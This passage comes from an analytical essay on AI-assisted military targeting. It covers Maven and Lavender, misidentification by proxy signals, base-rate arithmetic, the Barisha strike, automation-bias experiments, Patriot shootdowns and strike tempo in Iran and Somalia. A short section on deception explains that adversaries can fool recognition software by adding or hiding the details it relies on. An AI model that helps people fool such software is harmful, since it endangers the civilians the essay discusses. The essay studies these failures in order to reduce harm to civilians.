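None of these four tests used military vehicles seen from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with new footage of people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles in France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so no detector could have been trained on it. The best of the publicly available detectors tested scored about 29 percent. On a stricter measure, none scored above 10 percent for small objects seen from the air. These scores are low,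 although some detections lost marks only because the box around a tank left out its gun barrel. An armed force that trained a detector on its own pictures should do much better. Liezenga and colleagues also had to count tanks and family cars as one class, "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell them apart.

### When the program measures something else

Commanders want to know whether somebody is a fighter, but no sensor can measure that directly. A program has to rely on signs that can be measured, such as whom a person calls, where his phone is at night or how often he changes it. Fighters may differ from other people in all these ways. But a fighter's brother also calls him, and a family that has fled its home may change phones and addresses several times in a year. The program therefore finds people whose phone use resembles that of fighters,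 and its users may read the result as a list of fighters.

Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, reportedly made errors of this kind. Intelligence officers who had used it told the journalist Yuval Abraham in 2024 that it had flagged police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Maven can also take in location data from mobile phones, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That alone does not mean the US military selects people by their phone habits.

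A program can rely on the wrong cue even when the object is in plain view. Shaya took a standard collection of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle, on which the network was right 99 percent of the time, and blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these altered images still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, when guessing would give 10 percent. The ground around each type of vehicle apparently differed enough to identify it, whereas a human analyst would have noticed that the vehicle was missing.

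Relying on the background makes the network less accurate when the scene changes. In the test with new landscapes, the network given the whole picture was right 22.8 percent of the time, while one given only the vehicle was right 30.8 percent. Shaya also tested a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the ground even more.

### When fighters are rare

Because fighters are rare, even a program that wrongly flags far fewer civilians than the one in the earlier city example can pick out mostly civilians. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of 100,000 are fighters, and that a program catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of civilians. These numbers are invented. The program flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians, so about 52 percent of the people it flags are civilians. In general, if b is the share of fighters in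 the population, c the share of fighters caught and f the share of civilians wrongly flagged, the share of civilians among those flagged is

(1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × c]

The program's makers could truthfully advertise that it classifies nearly 99 percent of people correctly. To get the civilian share down to 10 percent, they would have to cut f to about one civilian in 1,000.

The result also depends heavily on where the program is used. If the force moves the program to a city where more civilians change phones often, f might rise from 1 to 3 percent. Civilians would then make up 77 percent of those flagged, but the program would catch as many fighters as before and might appear to be working normally.

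A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Another program with the same error rates, applied to the 1,890 people already flagged, would then still flag 810 fighters but only about ten civilians. But two programs that use the same phone records will mostly repeat each other's errors, as will reviewers who share one database.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was riding through the village in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. US aircraft attacked the van and fired again when the men fled from it. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

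Most of the American surveillance was watching the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for The Intercept, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and that the ground commander then called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version Airwars published, cites Manson's book as the source of the information about Maven.

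Barakat said the three of them were on their way home from work at an olive press. The dead men's relatives told NPR (2020) that the cousins ran a van service and were not combatants. The US military said they were combatants and, after a review, rejected the claim of civilian deaths on the grounds that the men had shown "hostile intent" by driving on after warning shots.

NPR sued to get that review and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). An aircraft had fired the warning shots across an unlit road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to understand them and stop. The military said it had also fired warning volleys near the village earlier, but Barakat said he and his friends had not noticed any. A pilot took an explosion after the strike as evidence of weapons in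 the van, but the reviewers could not establish what it was. An analyst recommended adding any secret intelligence that showed the men were fighters, but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had done so.

The reviewers doubted NPR's witnesses but apparently never contacted Barakat. They also complained that photographs of the van lacked metadata, which records when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that social media companies routinely remove it. In 2023 Central Command still called the allegations "not credible". The Pentagon never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi.

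The published evidence can't prove who the men were, but it gives very little reason to think they were fighters. If they were civilians, people misidentified them, not Maven. Maven's task was detection, or noticing that an object is there, and there was a vehicle. People handled identification, which meant establishing what the object was and who was in it. They did this within about a minute and relied on how the driver reacted to gunfire.

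This detection would count as a success in a test of accuracy, but it may have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to a van that nobody had been watching. Without it, the van might have passed unharmed, or it might have reached the ground troops a few hundred metres up the road, who could also have opened fire.

An algorithm can detect a person without identifying who he is, a distinction that supporters of Maven sometimes overlook. Kraus recounts an early success in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes during a raid. More than half of Maven's detections at the time were wrong, and even a correct one would not have distinguished a fighter from a frightened farmer hiding in the same bushes. Before the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, the strike cell had followed Ahmadi's car all day without learning who he was. Another Maven team member nevertheless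 wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner.

### Deception

Armies have long used decoys, and people fall for them. In a US Army exercise in late 2020, C4ISRNET reports, teams used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, then passed the information to a Marine missile unit. The inflatable was the intended target, so nobody had made a mistake, but the algorithm can evidently report a decoy as a tank.

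A program can be fooled in further ways because it may rely on details that a person would ignore. An adversary who works out which details matter can add or hide them, sometimes with changes that look meaningless to a person. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to such manipulation, and to jamming, as a requirement for radar recognition systems. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a CNA paper for the US Navy, also names software tampering as a general risk of AI.

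Civilians can suffer even when the deception only protects fighters. If fighters learn that the software doesn't flag a certain kind of van, they will use that kind. Once the force notices, it will probably adjust the software to flag such vans, including those of bakers and plumbers. Human crews react the same way to fighters in civilian clothes, but a software update takes effect everywhere the software runs, rather than only where one crew operates.

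### The same mistake in every copy

Copies of a program with identical settings will give the same answer to the same picture, so any flaw in one will be in all of them, whereas two human crews may judge the same scene differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 crews each meet an unusual type of school bus and each has a 2 percent chance of mistaking it for a military truck. If they judge independently, about two will be wrong, and it is practically impossible that all 100 will be. Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a program has been trained in a way that means it always mistakes this bus for a military truck. If 100 copies are in use, there is a 98 percent chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 2 percent chance that all of them do. The average is two mistakes in both cases, so comparing average error rates would not reveal the risk of 100 attacks on school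 buses.

Different crews can also make the same errors, because they share training and assumptions, such as the American belief that people leave their homes when they hear aircraft. But crews differ more than copies of one system do, so a crew is more likely to avoid an error that others make.

The Patriot air-defence system came close to repeating an error in this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and killed its two crew. Less than two weeks later, another battery mistook a US Navy jet for a different kind of missile, a ballistic missile, and shot it down. A British inquiry found that the system's programmed criteria for recognising the first kind of missile were too general and had contributed to the Tornado's loss. Those criteria were not specific to one battery.

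Maven was in use at more than 60 sites by 2018, and every US combatant command now has the Maven Smart System. Several companies have supplied its algorithms, so they may not all fail together. But programs from different companies can share a flaw if they were trained on the same pictures. The two networks that Shaya tested had different designs and early training, but both relied on the ground around the vehicle.

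Shared settings also make repair easier. Once somebody finds a fault, one update can correct every copy, whereas retraining 100 crews takes months. The force also needs to know which past attacks relied on the faulty version, so that it can look for other victims. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that Central Command, when asked about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that had killed a student, said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes for which an official had described using Maven. If that is true, investigators who discovered a fault today could not trace the people it had already harmed.

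### Language models and intelligence reports

Language models make different errors because they produce text instead of labels. A model writes a summary by repeatedly choosing words that fit what came before, and a sentence can fit well even if nothing in the reports supports it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sorts these errors into many kinds. Three would be especially dangerous in intelligence work: facts that are not in the original text, invented or wrongly attributed sources, and guesses that the model presents as certain.

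A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If a summary of the evidence on the building in Tabqa had left out that the evidence came from a single old report, the building would have looked like a much better target. Tired staff officers leave out such details too, but a model writes equally smoothly whether it has one old report or 20 new ones, so the reader can't tell from the prose which it had.

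Even a small error rate per statement can give a long document a substantial chance of containing an error. If each statement in a summary had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong (a figure made up for illustration), a summary with 30 statements would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one error.

How often models make such errors with real intelligence is unknown, because armed forces do not seem to have published a test that compares summaries with the reports behind them. The nearest public evidence concerns other tasks. In a 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests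 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports invented output in Air Force tests. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two chatbots' suggestions for military uses of language models, which were radically different almost every time. Such differences may be harmless in a list of ideas, but they would matter if two headquarters got different summaries of the same reports.

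Language models have improved a great deal since those exercises, so the exercises are weak evidence about today's error rates. They also can't show that the errors have gone away. An armed force could find out fairly easily whether the errors persist by having analysts check a sample of summaries line by line.

### Testing, restricted use and abstention

Engineers know about these errors and have ways to limit them. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a CNA study (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen 2021), recommends testing a system across the range of conditions in which a force expects to use it. It also recommends that commanders keep each mission's length and area within what planners assessed beforehand.

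Testing and retraining do work, at least for recognising equipment. In Ukraine, the US military collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and detection scores began to recover. But Manson stresses that this took time. A force that begins a war in an unfamiliar landscape may carry out thousands of strikes before its software has adjusted.

A test also depends on accurate labels. When Lekhak and colleagues checked an earlier version of their landmine collection, they found that the labels for two types of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points. The swapped labels had understated the software's accuracy, whereas strike records that count dead villagers as fighters, as at Tokhar, would overstate it.

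Restricting where and how a force uses a system reduces surprises. Luke Cropsey, the general in charge of the Air Force's battle-network programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators using a system for narrow tasks still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. This seems right for a program that looks for warships in open sea, where civilians are few and a wrong answer may stand out. It is less convincing for a program that ranks thousands of people by their phone records, because no operator has a sense of what the correct list would look like.

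A boundary on a map is not enough either, because conditions inside it change as snow falls, buildings collapse and displaced families move in. Accuracy also depends on the direction of view. When Shaya tested networks on radar images taken from a new height angle, accuracy averaged 57 percent if the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The aircraft's crew always knows the angle, so Shaya suggests that the program hand the image to an analyst when the nearest stored view is too different. This rule looks sensible and easy to apply, but Shaya did not measure how many errors it would prevent.

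Such a rule is a form of abstention, in which a program declines to answer doubtful cases. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes two measures of how well this works:

coverage = answers given / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

In an invented example, a program that gets 150 of 1,000 images wrong could decline to classify 300 of the images and get 14 of the other 700 wrong. Its coverage, the share of images it classifies, would be 70 percent, and its selective risk, the error rate on those images, would fall from 15 percent to 2 percent. The improvement depends on the program assigning low confidence to the images it would get wrong.

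In unfamiliar conditions, a machine may give wrong answers with high confidence. The Air Force program of 2021 gave answers at 90 percent confidence and was wrong about three times out of four, so making it abstain below 80 percent would not have prevented those errors. Shaya left ten vehicle types out of the training images for one angle and kept the other 30. When the gap between angles was largest, the network labeled 89.5 percent of the missing vehicles' images as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. It had no way to answer "unknown", and most of its wrong answers would have looked like ordinary identifications.

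Some programs use a separate alarm for unfamiliar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested one on four versions of a radar recognition network that differed only in their training runs. On the same 1,345 images, the alarm marked 48 percent as unfamiliar for one version and 92 percent for another, although the networks on average identified such images very well. A force using the second version would have sent nearly all the images to its analysts, mostly unnecessarily. *Know When to Abstain* calls abstention (declining to answer) under changed conditions "critical yet underexplored". Lekhak and colleagues note that researchers have tried a method for flagging uncertain answers about landmines and other munitions only on simulated data.

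Abstention also protects civilians only if the attack does not go ahead anyway. An autonomous weapon can hold its fire when its program cannot identify the target, and it should do so whatever the cause of the doubt. A decision-support system passes the blurred image to a person, who may have to decide from it within seconds while a commander waits for an answer.

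## People who trust the machine too much

A decision-support system can pass its doubtful cases to people, but they also have to approve its high-confidence answers. Their review protects civilians only if they notice the machine's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence, makes them less likely to notice.

### How many errors a human check removes

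Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

e × (1 − c)

Human review makes little difference if reviewers rarely catch the program's errors. If the program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, 5 percent of cases are still wrong after review. If they catch one error in twenty, 9.5 percent are still wrong, compared with 10 percent for an autonomous weapon that uses the same program with no reviewer.

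More accurate software can make the people who check it less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors from trusting automation too much when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an invented example, engineers cut a program's error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers who used to catch half of its errors relax and catch only one in twenty. Uncaught errors then fall only from 5 to 4.75 percent of the program's outputs.

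Reviewers usually see the machine's answer before they have formed their own, so they may look mainly for signs that it is right. They may have only seconds to check it. They also often work from the same data as the machine, so even a careful reviewer may repeat its mistake.

Habit weakens the check further. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), an opinion article, describes a medical radiation machine that kept stopping with unclear error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and the messages rarely meant anything. When the machine did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

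### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement. They asked participants to imagine directing an armed drone and showed them pictures of children and of the destruction a strike can cause. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol had been on it.

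After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of whether their answers were right.

| Participants | Right at first | Right after the robot disagreed | Changed their answer when it disagreed |
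|---|---|---|---|
| 135 students | 72.1% | 53.8% | 58.3% |
| 423 adults online | 65.0% | 41.3% | 67.3% |

The students' first answers were right in about 72 percent of rounds, so when the robot disagreed at random, it was wrong about 72 percent of the time. The students still changed their answers in most of these cases. Those who did had been less confident, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Its human appearance mattered little, since people still changed 65 percent of disputed answers when the verdict came from a plain device with a text box, which is closer to military software than a talking robot is.

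More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies", though many still did. A reviewer who has already recognised a family may therefore resist a program that calls them fighters.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task did not resemble military procedures, so these percentages should not be applied to a real strike cell. The participants had no relevant training and never learnt whether they or the robot had been right. They also could not look at the marked image again, whereas an analyst can often replay a video.

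### Advice that people could check

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task that allowed more checking. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learnt which features to look for and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

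After most answers, participants received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, including changes from wrong to right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore increase a novice's reliance on it. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

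People also defer to other people, as the planners of the Belgrade strike did. When the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Automation adds a new cause of harm only to the extent that reviewers question a machine less than they would have questioned the analyst it replaces.

### Cadets at West Point

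In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 percent, counting the rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. Both rates are much lower than those at which Holbrook's participants gave way. The measures differ, but the chance to check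 the advice against visible evidence probably explains part of the gap.

Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It suggests that trained people can resist bad advice better than civilians do, but it can't show that training was the reason. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. And they were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, without the fatigue and pressure of officers whose commander is waiting for an answer.

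Experienced people can also trust a machine too much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests, some in healthcare, in which experts often struggled to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

People may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in a military dilemma, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following the robot blindly. But people who trust a machine too much may not realise it, so these self-reports are weak evidence. The finding may also apply less to people who review targets, because they mostly face questions of fact, such as who is in a car.

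Experiments with civilians at a screen are most useful for showing when people defer to the machine, which is mainly when they are unsure and can't check. These experiments can't supply the value of c for a trained crew, which a force would have to measure by testing its own reviewers on its own software.

### Two Patriot crews in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet after the software mistook them for missiles. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. According to a UK government summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

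*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had helped to investigate the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period. The two wrong engagements amount to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the times American crews fired. When real missiles are so much rarer than friendly flights, even very accurate software will raise some false alarms, and the crew has to recognise them.

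The crews had little to help them do so. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so they depended heavily on their own displays. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly planes.

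US Central Command's investigators attributed the Tornado's misidentification to a failure of its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. They found no negligence, because the crew had followed the existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry criticised those procedures.

Hawley traces the crews' trust in the software to decisions the Army had made years earlier about training and staffing. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes confused one kind of aircraft or missile with another, but the Army did not teach operators this. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. An Army board concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

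In at least one of the shootdowns, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. Breaking Defense reports that Hawley later called an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

All three victims were allied airmen, but software with the same fault could also classify an airliner as a missile. Removing the automation would also have had a drawback. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles killed anyone in the coalition. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but in a heavier attack that could use up seconds they need.

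### How the Navy trained its Aegis crews

Like the Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system can detect, identify and attack air threats with varying degrees of automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy used these similar systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

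People who doubted the equipment were not always cautious about firing. The same manual told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct identifying reply. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes believed an airliner was descending towards them while their system showed it climbing.

Comparing the two services can't establish which approach is safer. The Vincennes killed far more people than the two Patriot errors, but a handful of accidents in different wars says little about the rate of mistakes. The Vincennes does show that reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct output, known as algorithm aversion. If they wrongly reject a share a of the machine's correct answers, the total share of wrong decisions is

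e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × a

If a machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, reviewers who accept all of its answers will also be wrong in 10 percent. Reviewers who catch half of its errors but reject a tenth of its correct answers will be wrong in 14 percent, made up of the 5 percent they missed and the 9 percent they wrongly rejected.

When a reviewer rejects a correct output from the machine, the consequences for civilians depend on what the output was. If the machine had identified a fighter, an attack does not take place, but if it had flagged a building as a hospital, patients may die. Review should therefore make it easy to reject a proposed target and hard to dismiss a warning about civilians.

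It is unclear how common such rejection is. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds and civilians in 45 percent. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent, or about 519). If they counted all of these, the figures include people who were right from the start and kept their answer, and the true rate of rejection would be much lower.

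### Twenty seconds for a name

For an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about the Israeli system Lavender. They told him that staff had checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The military then let officers rely on the lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man.

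At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours. Checking a person's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a militant's brother. If one error in twenty involved a woman (an invented share), the check would reduce errors from ten in every 100 names to nine and a half.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

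These accounts disagree about how long reviewers took, but Abraham's also describes a policy. If commanders accept a 10 percent error rate and tell officers to check only a target's sex, the officers may know full well that the machine makes mistakes. The failure would then be institutional, and warning reviewers about automation bias would not correct it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

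### More decisions for fewer people

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project about current practice. It argues that militaries are handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, told Democracy Now! that militaries link several types of algorithm, each with its own flaws, so that the output of one feeds into another.

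Results are harder to review when one program builds on the output of another. Suppose one program detects a car, a second links a phone to it and a third ranks it as an urgent target. A reviewer who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the link to the phone was doubtful. To check the result, the reviewer would need to see each step and how certain it was.

Software also lets fewer people handle more decisions. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports an American objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, while 2,000 people would each have two hours. Many of these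 decisions may not be about whom to attack, but a smaller staff can easily end up checking each one less.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who approve strikes recommended by AI. Witnesses warned the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

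### Designing a better review

A common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did this and still gave way to the machine in most cases, so an independent first judgement is not enough if the reviewer can quietly change it. It would be safer to have the reviewer and the program judge separately, and to stop the attack if they disagree, at least until somebody finds new evidence.

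Suppose, as an invented example, that the program mistakes 5 percent of civilians for fighters, and so does a reviewer who has not seen its answer. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.25 percent of civilians. If the reviewer instead sees the program's answer first and corrects one error in twenty, 4.75 percent of civilians will still be mistaken for fighters, 19 times as many. Independent review would help less if the program and the reviewer used the same misleading video. It would also take more staff time and cause the force to miss some genuine targets.

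Holbrook and colleagues suggest slowing people down, for example by making them think for a while before the AI's advice appears or by showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust when people used AI to plan healthy meals. A strike cell that feels it has no time may treat a compulsory pause as an obstacle, so the measure needs testing there.

Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley reports that after the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes certifying the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons, and sharing lessons from mishaps. Deveraux argues that people always control such weapons because they design them, choose their missions and decide when and where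 to use them. Someone with only that kind of control could prevent a reckless launch but couldn't correct the weapon if it misidentified a target an hour later.

Trained people still depend on what others tell them about the software. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively as when they were told it was still in testing. In the experiment, this label had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, though relying on it would be sensible in a real force. A maker's claim that its program is "tested" could mislead trained officers in the same way if the tests took place in a different landscape from the one where they use it.

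Showing the age of the data would give reviewers a reason to doubt an answer that otherwise looks certain. Neither Holbrook nor the West Point researchers tested this. At Minab, commanders reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence, which suggests that a date on the screen is not enough. Reviewers also need the time and authority to hold a target back until they have checked it.

A force can find out whether any of these measures work by mixing known mistakes into a realistic exercise and counting how many its reviewers catch. It should also count how many genuine targets they reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake. The exercise would also show how long a useful check takes. If a check takes 20 minutes, one person can check 24 targets in an eight-hour shift, so a commander who wants to attack 1,000 targets that day needs 42 reviewers.

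## More attacks, and what the casualty record shows

Total civilian harm can rise even if software and careful review make each attack less likely to harm civilians, because the force may attack more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force makes 100 attacks and 5 percent of them, or five, harm civilians. If new software halves that rate to 2.5 percent but lets the force make 400 attacks, ten of them harm civilians.

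If N₀ and r₀ are the number of attacks and the harm rate before the change, and N₁ and r₁ are the same figures afterwards, harm falls only if

r₀ / r₁ > N₁ / N₀

The rate must fall by a larger factor than the number of attacks rises. In the example, attacks rise fourfold, so the rate would have to drop below 1.25 percent. This assumes that a harmful attack hurts as many people as before. If that number changes too, r should be the average number of casualties per attack.

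Supporters of faster targeting could reply that more attacks now may shorten the war. This argument depends on the attacks ending the war. If they did so in one month, with 400 attacks at the lower rate, there would be ten harmful attacks, compared with 60 in a year of 100 attacks a month at the higher rate.

### The pace of US strikes

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). A force also needs aircraft, missiles and crews to turn recommendations into attacks. Still, in the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

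Other totals differ slightly. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a figure of more than 11,000 targets in 30 days. All these totals count targets, and one target may take several weapons, so they are only a rough guide to the number of attacks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the opening assault on Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Independent cites an Airwars analysis that found the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in their first 100 hours in Iran than the coalition against ISIS did in its first six months. The second comparison is less informative than it looks, because it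 includes Israel's attacks and Iran has far more bases, factories and launchers than ISIS had.

It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. The first day's targets came largely from lists that staff had prepared before the war, and the pace then fell by two-thirds, to an average of about 325 a day over the next 37 days. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. However, the Reuters story linked to that figure dates from 20 March, when the total can't yet have been that high. Maven's share may well have been large, but the citation doesn't establish it.

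The speed did not produce a short war either. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the first strikes. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In this war, at least, civilians have faced more attacks without the benefit of an early peace.

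### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. It came into use in Iraq and Syria the same month, but the number of strikes it supported there is still secret. Shabibi therefore studied Somalia for the investigation that The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the main figures.

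| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

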